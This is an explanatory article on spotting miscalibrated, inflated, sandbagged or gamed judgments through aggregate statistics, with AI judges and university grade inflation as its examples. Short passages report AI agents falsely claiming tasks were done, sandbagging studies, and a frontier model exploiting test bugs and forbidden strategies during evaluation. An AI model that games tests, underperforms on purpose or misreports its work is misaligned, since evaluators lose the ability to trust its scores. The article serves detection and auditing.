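# Detecting miscalibrated or gamed AI judgments from their aggregate statistics

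## What a large set of judgments shows that a single one cannot

An AI judge is an AI system that scores, grades, or passes and fails other work. Testing agencies use such systems to mark essays and spoken answers, developers use them to rate other models and choose training data, and some scientists let them write peer reviews. AI systems also take tests themselves, and developers, regulators and customers act on the scores. People usually check judgments one at a time, for example by reading an essay and deciding whether its grade is fair. An aggregate check compares the whole set of judgments with what accurate judging would have produced. The analyst looks at what share of the work passed, how the scores spread over the scale, which answers were wrong together, and how all of this changed over time. Most of the methods are older than today's AI and come from research on grade inflation,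 from fraud forensics, from studies of peer review, and from psychometrics, the statistics of mental and educational tests.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,019 runs of AI agents operating computers and phones, had human annotators label each run a success or a failure, and asked 27 AI models to judge the same recordings. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs, but the reported error rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 53%, GPT-4o about 59% and the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B about 74%. Each wrong pass is easy to defend on its own. Typically the agent had left the task incomplete but claimed at the end that it was done, and the judges relied far more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. Some of these records also misled trained annotators at first. The excess of passes is visible only in the totals, where Sonnet 4.6 passed roughly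 114 failed runs and failed roughly 11 successful ones.

### How many judgments it takes

Sun and colleagues had a human label for every run. A school or company that uses a judge usually has no such labels and must reason from the pass rate. Suppose 70% of some kind of work should pass, and the judge passes 78%.

If 70% of the work deserves to pass and a judge passes 78%, that means 15 or 16 passes in 20 cases instead of 14, which is too small a difference to be evidence of a problem. A perfectly accurate judge grading many batches of 20 would pass 14 in many of them, 12 or 16 in quite a few, and 19 in hardly any, depending on which work was in each batch. That range of possible results, with how often each one occurs, is a distribution. The standard error measures its width, which is roughly how far a batch's pass rate typically differs from the long-run rate by luck. For pass/fail scores,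 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. With p at 70% and n at 20, the standard error is 10.2 percentage points, so the excess of 8 points is about 0.8 standard errors. An accurate judge would pass 16 or more of the 20 about a quarter of the time.

With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 1.45 points, so the same excess is 5.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in ten million tries.

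The analyst uses a hypothesis test, starting from the null hypothesis that nothing is wrong and luck explains any gap, then calculating how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A common convention is to flag any result more than 1.96 standard errors from the expected value, in either direction. This flags an accurate judge 5% of the time, which is the check's false-positive rate. A firm that runs the check every week on an honest judge should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year.

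Passing the check means little when the sample is small. With 20 cases, the check would catch the 78% judge about one time in twenty. That judge's excess reaches the alarm line at about 126 cases, and a four-in-five chance of catching it takes about 240. Smaller faults require far more cases, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. An excess of 2 points needs about 2,000 cases just to reach the line.

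The 70% is uncertain too, just as the 78% is. If it comes from people who graded a separate sample of 200, its standard error is about 3.2 points. Combining the two errors with Miller's formula for a difference makes the gap about 2.3 standard errors instead of 5.5, which is still concerning but no longer overwhelming evidence.

### Related judgments carry less information

The formula assumes that each case is independent, but real sets contain groups of related cases. For example, twenty-five essays may answer the same prompt, or one student may have written six of them. A judge that misreads the prompt misreads it for all twenty-five essays, so its errors are correlated and the twenty-fifth essay adds little information about the judge.

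Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. With the same correlation, the 1,000 essays on 40 prompts in the example above have an effective sample size of about 294, and the excess falls from 5.5 standard errors to 3.0.

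The size of the correction varies a good deal between tests. Miller compared the naive standard error with one that allows for families on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. An extreme case is *KinyaMed* (2026), whose evaluation set has 17,942 rows built by rearranging nine sentences. An error bar computed over those rows estimates only how much the score would change with more rearrangements of the same nine sentences, which is not useful to know.

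Adding judges also provides little new information when their votes are highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes within juries of Qwen3 models. By the design-effect formula, nine such votes provide barely more information than one.

### Four faults and their traces

A set of judgments can be distorted for several reasons, which need different remedies. Honest miscalibration is a systematic error that is unintended and serves no purpose. Inflation is scoring work above what its quality warrants. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, and gaming is raising or lowering a score by means that do not reflect the quality being measured. These categories overlap. For example, the lenient judges in *OSReward* inflated their scores, but nothing suggests they did so deliberately.

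| Fault | Usual trace | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest miscalibration | Spread and shape: too few scores at the ends of the scale | A normal-looking mean, because errors at the two ends cancel |
| Inflation | Mean: too high against a reference. Trend: rising while the work stays the same | The lack of a fixed reference |
| Sandbagging | Mean: low on the tests that matter. Answer pattern: answers crowded on a few options, easy items missed | Failure on the hard items only |
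| Gaming | Shape: an excess just past a threshold. Answer pattern: success far beyond the rest of the record. Trend: a jump once the score counts | Raised and lowered scores in balance |

Part of this mapping comes from work on human examiners. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes severity and leniency as scores that are consistently too low or too high, and central tendency as scores gathered around the midpoint. AI judges show both patterns. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), models scored 597 clock drawings, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of them, matching the best system trained specifically for the task. Two clinicians might also differ by a point on a single drawing. But across the full set, the model underused 0 and 5, the scores that matter most in screening, giving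 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Showing it 30 scored examples from across the scale did not correct this.

Leniency is easier to see, as long as several judges score the same work. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B gave higher average marks than four other judges on all five criteria. That makes it the most lenient of the five judges, but it doesn't show whether the other four were right. When inflation builds up slowly, as with grades at Harvard, it is better to look at the trend over time.

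Deliberate faults are harder to detect because whoever commits them may also be trying to hide them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure because it is strategic and depends on context. Clumsy sandbagging leaves a clear pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which the small model Llama-3-8B, told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, favoured certain answer positions whatever the question. More careful sandbagging may leave almost no trace. For *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained models to scan code for security flaws but not report the ones that are hard to find. Such a model's record looks like that of an honest,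 slightly less skilled reviewer.

Gaming can distort a measurement so much that it becomes unreliable. The evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. The researchers use "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, which is sensible because scores alone cannot establish intent.

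Some gaming makes results pile up at a threshold, such as the pass mark in manipulated school exams. But Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that people who grade their competitors can lower some scores and raise others so that the overall distribution looks just as it would if they were honest.

### One number, two unknowns

Every pattern in the table could have an innocent explanation, because a score reflects both the work and the judge, and nobody observes the two separately. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models the observed score as the true state of the work, plus an effect of the rater, plus noise. A high pass rate can therefore result from a lenient judge or good work, and a narrow spread can result from a judge that avoids extreme scores or work of even quality.

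Zhang and Esposito's data show how a change of reviewers can hide a real trend. Human reviewers scored 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent had conducted between March and August 2026. In May a second reviewer joined and took about half of each batch. This reviewer was stricter than the first by 0.79 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), which lowered a batch's average by about 0.4 and flattened the raw trend. After adjustment for who had scored each interview, the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches. A consistent gap between their scores within a batch reflects a difference between the reviewers, as long as neither systematically gets the harder interviews. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets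 about technical problems, which also suggests that the agent improved.

Without some overlap of this kind, more data does not help. *GIM* (2026) reports that the AI judges marking its test differ in leniency by up to a third of the range of ability among the models tested. A researcher who brings in a new judge cannot tell a stronger model from a more lenient judge until the new judge has scored the existing answers. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves a more general result. If each rating depends on both an item's quality and how the rater responds to the item's viewpoint, two items can swap places in true quality without any rating changing, so no procedure can recover the right order from the ratings alone.

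The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) found that about half of pupils in grades 4 to 12 used to get the top mark for speaking on Texas's English proficiency test, but only about 10% have done so each year since 2018. That year, pupils began recording answers on a computer instead of talking with a teacher, and the state introduced automated scoring. Educators blame the new test. The state's education agency replied that results often shift when everyone faces a standardized assessment, which would be consistent with teachers having marked too generously before. Because the test format and the scoring changed at the same time, the fall in scores is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

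A similar dispute followed over the state's main school exam. The teachers' union Texas AFT noted that roughly a quarter of written responses on one English exam got zero when humans scored them in spring, compared with about 8 in 10 in the autumn round, after automated scoring began. Officials answered that many autumn candidates were retaking an exam they had failed. Rescoring by humans is better evidence because the work stays the same and only the judge changes. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), more than a third of the exams that the Dallas school district sent for rescoring received higher scores. But the district chose which exams to send, presumably the ones it thought were scored too low, so the share is weak evidence about the rest.

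### Which cases are wrong

Suppose the 78% pass rate is still suspect after all of this, and the judge is in fact too lenient. The judge passed 780 of 1,000 essays, when only about 700 deserved to pass. The pass rate is evidence of this excess, but we can't tell from it which essays should have failed.

The excess of 80 passes doesn't show how many passes are wrong, because it is the number of wrong passes minus the number of wrong fails. It could come from 80 wrong passes and no wrong fails, in which case about one in ten passes is wrong. It could also come from 200 wrong passes and 120 wrong fails, in which case about one in four is wrong.

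Some methods are designed to detect a pattern across a set of judgments without identifying which judgments produced it. The null hypothesis of a test by Stelmakh, Shah and Singh is that no reviewer's ranking of other people's work depends on the reviewer's own submission. Rejecting it means that at least one reviewer's ranking does, but doesn't identify the reviewer. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified or written 10.6% of the sentences in peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. It treated the whole collection as a mixture of human and AI text and estimated the proportions without classifying individual reviews. An organiser can respond to that figure by changing the rules for everyone, but an author who suspects a particular reviewer needs other evidence.

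## Choosing a reference: what grade inflation research teaches

The example in the last section assumed that 70% of the work deserved to pass. A real auditor has to estimate that figure, and every source for it has errors. Grade inflation researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because grades have risen and there is rarely a direct record of how good the work was.

At Harvard College, flat As (those without a minus) made up 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the dean of undergraduate education. The excess in 2025 is 36 percentage points if the reference year is 2005, but 20 if it is 2015, which Claybaugh suggests as a possible target while noting that grading was "not overly stringent" that year. The excess also depends on which grades are counted. *A proposal for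 updating grading policies* (Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, 2026) puts As at two-thirds of letter grades, presumably because that figure leaves out pass/fail courses.

### Four explanations for the same rise

Better students, easier courses, laxer grading and changes in students' course choices would all raise the share of As, so we can't separate these causes using the share alone.

Course choice is the easiest explanation to check. If students split evenly between a course that gives 30% As and one that gives 70%, the overall share of As is 50%. If four-fifths of them take the second course instead, the share rises to 62% without any instructor changing a standard. Harvard students choose courses partly for easier grades, according to Claybaugh. But most individual courses show the same curve as the whole college, with a slow rise in the early 2010s, a faster one later and a jump during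 the year of remote teaching. Students moving between courses can't explain a rise within them, unless the mix of students in each course changed too.

The evidence on whether courses have become easier is mixed. Students reported 5.55 hours of work outside class for each course in spring 2015 and 6.30 hours in spring 2025. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026), an analysis of about 130,000 course evaluations, found that reported hours also rose between fall 2023 and spring 2026. So courses don't seem to take less time, but they may still be easier. Instructors in reading-heavy subjects told Claybaugh's office that they had cut their reading lists, and students with less practice at difficult prose may need just as long to read a shorter list. The extra hours also give some support to the idea that students now do better work.

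Without a fixed test, it is hard to tell whether the students themselves are better. Harvard's class of 2029 arrived with a median high school average of 3.89 out of 4, but high school grades have been rising too. National reading scores for final-year high school students fell between 2015 and 2024, though that is weak evidence about the few whom Harvard admits.

The best evidence for laxer grading at Harvard came after Claybaugh's report. Bilger (2026), in *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation*, relays figures from the dean: flat As fell about 7 points, to 53.4%, in the fall term of 2025, before any cap existed. Students are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few months. Some instructors may have set harder exams, and the comparison is between one term and a full year, but instructors' discretion probably accounts for a good part of the drop. About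 half of the faculty in Claybaugh's survey had said they could not award the grades students had earned.

Comparing departments could help, since students who take courses in both philosophy and physics connect the two, as shared batches did for the interview reviewers in the last section. If these students regularly get higher grades in philosophy, either philosophy grades more leniently or they are better at it, which may well be why they chose it. Rinard (2026) reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share of students getting As in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year. If physics had loosened its grading equally, comparing the two departments would show no change.

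### Holding the work fixed

The Harvard data lack a comparison between students who did equally well on an unchanged test. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) made one in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, using a public liberal arts college where two required science courses reused their final exams. In each course, 9 of the 12 finals set for the 2001–2012 entrants were identical to one from another year. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.060 points a year on a four-point scale, or about two-thirds of a letter grade over the period. The final counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade, so improvement on the rest of the coursework may have contributed to the rise. If exam questions leaked, later students would know less than their scores suggest, and grading would have loosened by more than the estimate shows.

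Without a fixed exam, researchers have to adjust for whatever they can measure. Denning and colleagues found that first-year grade averages at nine large public universities rose by 0.019 points a year between 1990 and 2000. Among students with the same admission test scores, home area, major and first-semester courses, the rise was 0.014 points a year. These differences therefore account for about a quarter of the trend. The rest is inflation only if students didn't improve in ways the researchers didn't measure.

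*Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026), by England's university regulator, covers 142 universities and colleges, where the share of first-class degrees rose from 15.8% in 2010–11 to 28.8% in 2023–24. The regulator, the Office for Students, used a model that predicts 17.7% for 2023–24 from students' entry qualifications, ages and subjects. It calls the remaining gap of about 11 percentage points "unexplained" and accepts that better teaching could be responsible. The model counts every first awarded in 2010–11 as explained, so its baseline includes any leniency that already existed. Entry qualifications are themselves grades, and teachers set many of them during the pandemic. If those grades were too generous, the model predicts too many firsts and understates the unexplained part.

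In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues re-examined 66 archived scripts from England's main school-leaving exam in mathematics, sat in 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, all with known grades. They retyped the questions and copied out the answers by hand so that the judges couldn't guess a script's age from its appearance. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics, who didn't know the study's purpose, then made 5,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, choosing the better mathematician each time. A statistical model turned these choices into a single scale, on which a B from 1996 or 2012 was about level with an E, the lowest pass, from the 1960s.

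Judges in such a study might prefer scripts that answer easy questions completely. Jones and colleagues tested this by writing a perfect answer to every question and having judges compare the answers in the same way. A preference for easy questions should have reversed the order of the years, but the 1960s papers came out ahead again. The study found no decline between 1996 and 2012, but that comparison used only 24 scripts and could easily have missed a modest decline. The judges also applied today's idea of good mathematics, which may differ from what examiners valued in 1964.

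A fixed test can mislead when the groups taking it differ. Jones and colleagues describe an English university whose unchanged diagnostic test seemed to show that a fail in 1991 was worth a B in 2001. But in 1991 the university had tested only students it considered at risk, while in 2001 it tested everyone on courses with substantial mathematics.

### Five references for an AI judge

Someone auditing an AI judge can choose from much the same kinds of evidence.

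| Reference | What it can identify | Cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own past scores | When scores changed | Very little, if someone kept them | The starting level may have been wrong, and the work may have changed |
| Other judges | Which judge is more lenient on the same work | Running several judges | Leniency that all of them share doesn't show |
| Human labels | How far the scores are off, and on which items | Expert time for every item | The people may be lenient or inconsistent |
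| Later outcomes | Whether work that passed held up | Months or years of waiting | Rejected work often has no outcome, and the judgment can affect the outcome |
| Anchor set (fixed items with trusted labels) | Whether the judge changed | Labelling once, then rescoring and keeping the items secret | The items may leak or stop resembling current work |

Past scores are the natural place to start because they are easy to get, but they only show change. A judge that has passed 78% of the work every month for two years looks steady, even if the correct pass rate was 70% all along.

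Other judges are a weak reference when they influence one another. Harvard instructors told Claybaugh that they consider how their colleagues grade, because nobody wants to be an outlier and strict graders fear losing students. A whole faculty can become more lenient this way without anyone standing out. AI judges trained on similar data, or on each other's output, could likewise share a bias.

Human labels are the usual standard, and they can show both the overall error and the individual mistakes, but labellers' own mistakes distort the comparison. Suppose 70% of the work is truly good, and the labellers pass all of it along with one in ten of the bad items. They will pass 73%, so a perfect judge looks 3 points too strict, and the excess of the 78% judge shrinks from 8 points to 5. Random mistakes don't cancel out. If labellers get one item in ten wrong, equally often for good and bad work,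 they pass 66%, because there is more good work to fail by mistake than bad work to pass. The perfect judge then looks 4 points too lenient.

An AI judge can also agree with people because it has learned their leniency. A model trained to imitate Harvard's 2025 grades would give about 60% As and agree closely with the faculty. It helps to have several people label each item independently, without seeing the AI's verdict, and check whether they agree, though this won't reveal whether they have all become too lenient. Asking which of two pieces is better, as Jones and colleagues did, usually gets more consistent answers than asking for a grade, and it cancels out differences in severity between labellers. But it only produces a ranking, so someone still has to set the pass mark.

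Grading can change later outcomes, which makes them a less objective reference than they seem. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) measured the leniency of high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland by how far their grades exceeded what students' test scores and other characteristics predicted. Having mathematics and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient lowered students' test scores the next year by about 0.02 standard deviations. Poor later results can therefore be a sign that grades were too high, but lenient grading can also have partly caused them. By contrast, leniency specifically at the pass mark raised high school graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, so an auditor who judged grading by graduation rates would count that leniency in the teachers' favour.

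Outcomes are also missing for much of the work being judged. A company that uses an AI judge to screen job applicants can see how the people it hired turned out, but it learns nothing about those it rejected, so it can find applicants the judge wrongly passed but hardly ever those it wrongly failed.

An anchor set, like the reused science exams, keeps the items the same, so a change in their scores beyond the judge's usual run-to-run variation comes from the judge. This makes the set useful for later monitoring, but it has to exist before the change happens. Jones and colleagues had no scripts from the 1970s and 1980s, so they could not say when in that period standards had fallen.

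For most auditors, the best first step is to have people carefully label a random sample of current work. This gives an estimate of the present error, and the same items can then serve as the anchor set. Once outcomes are known, auditors can check the labels against them.

### What compression at the top destroys

If a judge adds half a point to every score and no score reaches the top of the scale, an auditor who discovers this can subtract the half point. Compression is worse, because once good and excellent work have the same score, no correction to the scores can separate them.

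Entropy measures how much a reader could learn from a grade. It equals −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p is the share of students with each grade. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Harvard's subcommittee reports that about two-thirds of letter grades are As and almost 85% are A or A−. If another 10% are B+ and 5% are lower, the entropy is about 1.38 bits. The subcommittee also offers instructors an advisory distribution of 20% A, 30% A−, 30% B+ and 20% lower, which has an entropy of 1.97 bits. Two students picked at random would have the same grade 49% of the time under the first distribution and 26% under the advisory one.

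The subcommittee's percentile ranks show how this affects individual students. Students with the same grade all receive the average of the places they occupy. In a course of 100 with 20 As and 80 A−s, an A puts a student at about the 90th percentile and an A− at the 40th. With 70 As and 30 A−s, an A puts a student at the 65th percentile and an A− at the 15th. An A no longer distinguishes a student much, while a single A− from a strict instructor badly hurts a student's standing. Harvard's cutoff for its highest honours is now so close to a perfect 4.0 that eligibility depends on averages calculated to five decimal places.

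High entropy does not guarantee good grading. Grades assigned at random in the advisory proportions would also have 1.97 bits of entropy, but they would contain no information about the work.

### Harvard's cap on As

Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that in May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit the number of As in a course to 20% of its undergraduates, plus four. The rule takes effect in fall 2027. A course of 10 can give six As and a course of 100 can give 24. Because small courses can give proportionally more As, the subcommittee expected the overall share of As to be about 34%. There is no limit on A−, and instructors can opt out by grading their course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty also voted to use average percentile rank instead of grade averages for honours and prizes.

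Supporters of the cap see inflation as a problem that no instructor can solve alone. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that professors who kept their standards would see enrolments plummet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Harvard caps A’s as selective colleges attack grade inflation*. A limit that applies to all instructors removes that penalty. Supporters also point out that Harvard's rules reserve the A for "extraordinary distinction", which most of a class can hardly achieve. On that definition, better students would be a reason to raise the standard for an A.

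Opponents of the cap think a grade should describe a student's work, regardless of how classmates perform. Rao (2026), in *Harvard’s grade cap won’t restore academic standards*, objects that in an unusually strong class, some students who earned top marks will get lower ones. Speaking to GBH, a Boston broadcaster, the historian Alison Frank Johnson asked why the share of students who excel should be exactly 20%. The editorial board of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, similarly argues in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that courses can share a grading standard without having the same distribution of grades, especially advanced courses that only very well-prepared students take. About 94% of the roughly 800 students who answered a survey opposed the cap or leaned against it, many of them worried about competition with classmates.

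The supporters have the better argument about incentives, but the opponents are right about measurement. Suppose two courses have 100 students each, and 40 students in the first and 8 in the second did work that deserves an A. If both instructors use their full allowance of 24 As, the total of 48 is correct, but 16 students in the first course miss an A they deserved and 16 in the second get one they didn't earn. Percentile ranks have the same weakness, since they treat the middle student of every course as equally good.

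Grades can also go wrong within a single course. Suppose an instructor used to give 60 As, and those 60 students include the 24 best, but the exam was too easy to show which ones they are. If the instructor chose 24 of the 60 roughly at random, only about 10 of the best would be chosen. The grade distribution would look the same as if the instructor had chosen perfectly.

A cap can still make grades more accurate if it leads instructors to assess students better. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) reports that some performance courses are moving from "vibes-based" grading to more concrete measures, while others are considering dropping letter grades. The share of As can't show whether the new measures identify the best performers.

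Limits on a distribution can also encourage people to meet them in unhelpful ways. Wellesley College capped the average grade at B+ in courses with more than 10 students. Harvard's subcommittee notes that this gave instructors a reason to lower some students' grades so they could give more As to others.

An operator can impose the same kind of rule on an AI judge by telling it to pass the top 70% of every batch. This forces the judge to rank the work, which may reduce compression. But the pass rate will then be 70% however well the judge ranks, even if the work gets better or worse. English exam boards face a similar problem because their methods for setting grade boundaries largely hold the distribution of grades constant from year to year. Cambridge Assessment's *Does comparative judgement provide an effective means of maintaining standards in mathematics?* tested whether experts comparing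 scripts could provide evidence of real changes in performance, so that results could reflect them. The researchers found the method promising as an addition to the statistics.

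## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

An auditor can use a sample of work labelled by people to estimate how often the judge passes correct work and how often it fails incorrect work. The auditor can then use those two rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate and estimate what share of the work is correct. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

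### From the true rate to the observed one

Let θ be the share of the work that is truly correct. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct work it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of incorrect work it fails. Correct work contributes q1·θ to the pass rate. Incorrect work makes up 1 − θ of the total, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q0 of it. The observed pass rate p is the sum:

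p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to AI judges. Its example judge passes 90% of correct work (q1 = 0.9) and fails 70% of incorrect work (q0 = 0.7). If half the work is correct, the judge rightly passes 45% of the total and wrongly passes 15%, for a pass rate of 60%. The estimator corrects this to 50%, the true share.

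The same judge can overstate or understate the true rate, depending on how much of the work is correct. It passes 30% of incorrect work and fails 10% of correct work. These errors cancel when 75% of the work is correct, because 30% of the incorrect quarter and 10% of the correct three-quarters are both 7.5% of the total. The judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. If the 78% pass rate from the earlier example came from this judge, the best estimate of the true rate would be 80%, so the grades would not be inflated.

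*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the effect in real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when about 20% of pairs truly match. The raw match rate between AI reviewers was close to that, and the correction moved it by less than a percentage point. Pairs of reviewers that included a human had raw rates of 5% to 8%, and the formula lowers a raw 5% to about 2%.

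The judge's errors also shrink the differences between systems. If one system is right 50% of the time and another 60%, the example judge passes 60% and 66% of their answers. The true difference is multiplied by q1 + q0 − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, and which is 0.6 here. The two judges imagined earlier both passed 780 essays when 700 deserved it, but the one with 80 wrong passes and no wrong fails has a J of 0.73, while the one with 200 wrong passes and 120 wrong fails has a J of 0.16. If the true rate rose by 10 points, the second judge's pass rate would rise by less than 2.

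The method also works for scores with more than two levels, using a table of how often the judge gives each possible score to work that deserves a particular score. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate to about 265.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

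The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each has its own error. Its variance, the square of the standard error, is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

where n is the number of items that only the judge scored. The calibration sample is the set of items that both people and the judge labelled, and it contains m0 incorrect and m1 correct items.

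Suppose the example judge passes 60% of 1,000 items, and the calibration sample has 100 items of each kind. An analyst who treats the verdicts as true would report 60%, give or take 3 points, but the true rate of 50% is well outside that range. The corrected estimate is 50%, give or take about 10 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the calibration sample, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies all of it. Running the judge on a million more items would reduce the margin only to about 9 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that more automated judgments reduce only the first of the three terms in the variance.

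Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates near the crossover, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. To compute the corrected intervals, they add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each calibration count, so that a perfect record in a small sample isn't treated as proof that the judge never errs.

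*MemoReason* (2026) reports that a person agreed with its judge on all 200 calibration items, and notes that the judge's true rate of correct verdicts could still be as low as 98.2%. That limit is a little optimistic, because the 200 items included both matching and non-matching answers, and each kind needs its own estimate. With 100 of each, the lower limit for each would be 96.4%.

### Designing the calibration sample

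The number of labels needed depends heavily on the pass rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide when the example judge passes 30%. But for this judge, a 30% pass rate means that almost nothing is correct, and the interval is narrow partly because it is cut off at zero. At a 60% pass rate, the variance formula implies that an interval this narrow needs about 640 labels, even with unlimited automated verdicts.

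The split between correct and incorrect items also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of about ten of each to estimate both error rates, then choosing m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√κ. Here m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct items to label, p is the share of work the judge passes, and κ is the judge's error rate on incorrect work divided by its error rate on correct work. This puts more labels on the more common kind of item and on the kind the judge gets wrong more often. With 200 labels, the formula gives the example judge about 160 incorrect and 40 correct items when it passes 30% of the work, and about 60 incorrect and 140 correct when it passes 80%.

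Nobody knows which items are incorrect before labelling them. If one item in ten is incorrect, finding 60 incorrect ones takes about 600 labels. Searching only among the items the judge failed would take fewer labels, but it would ruin the estimate of the judge's specificity. The judge has already failed every incorrect item found there, so its specificity would appear to be 100%.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes collecting more human ratings for the types of case where the judge's ratings predict them poorly. If the judge treats long and short answers differently, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for each group, correcting each group's pass rate, and then averaging the results.

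A simpler method is to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. If the 200 calibration items are a random sample of the work, the share that people passed is an unbiased estimate of θ, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The correction's margin is 10 points, so in this example using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues derive when the correction does better than human labels alone. Both rates must be at least about 85%, and if both are 90%, the correction does better only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

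### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), makes better use of a random sample. Introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, it measures the judge's average error on the labelled items and subtracts it from the pass rate on the rest. If the judge passed 60% of the labelled items and people passed 50%, the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high, so PPI corrects a 60% pass rate on the remaining items to 50%. PPI doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so it avoids dividing by a small number.

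A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

θ = (human pass rate on the sample) + λ·(judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The bracket uses the judge's verdicts to indicate whether the labelled sample was unusually good or bad. If the judge passes a smaller share of the labelled items than of the others, the sample was probably a bit worse than average, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. At 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and at 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how well the verdicts track the human labels. If the judge also gives probabilities, the formula can use them.

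For the running example, with 1,000 items scored by the judge alone and a random 200 that people labelled too, the published variance formulas give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | ±3 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±10.3 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 points |

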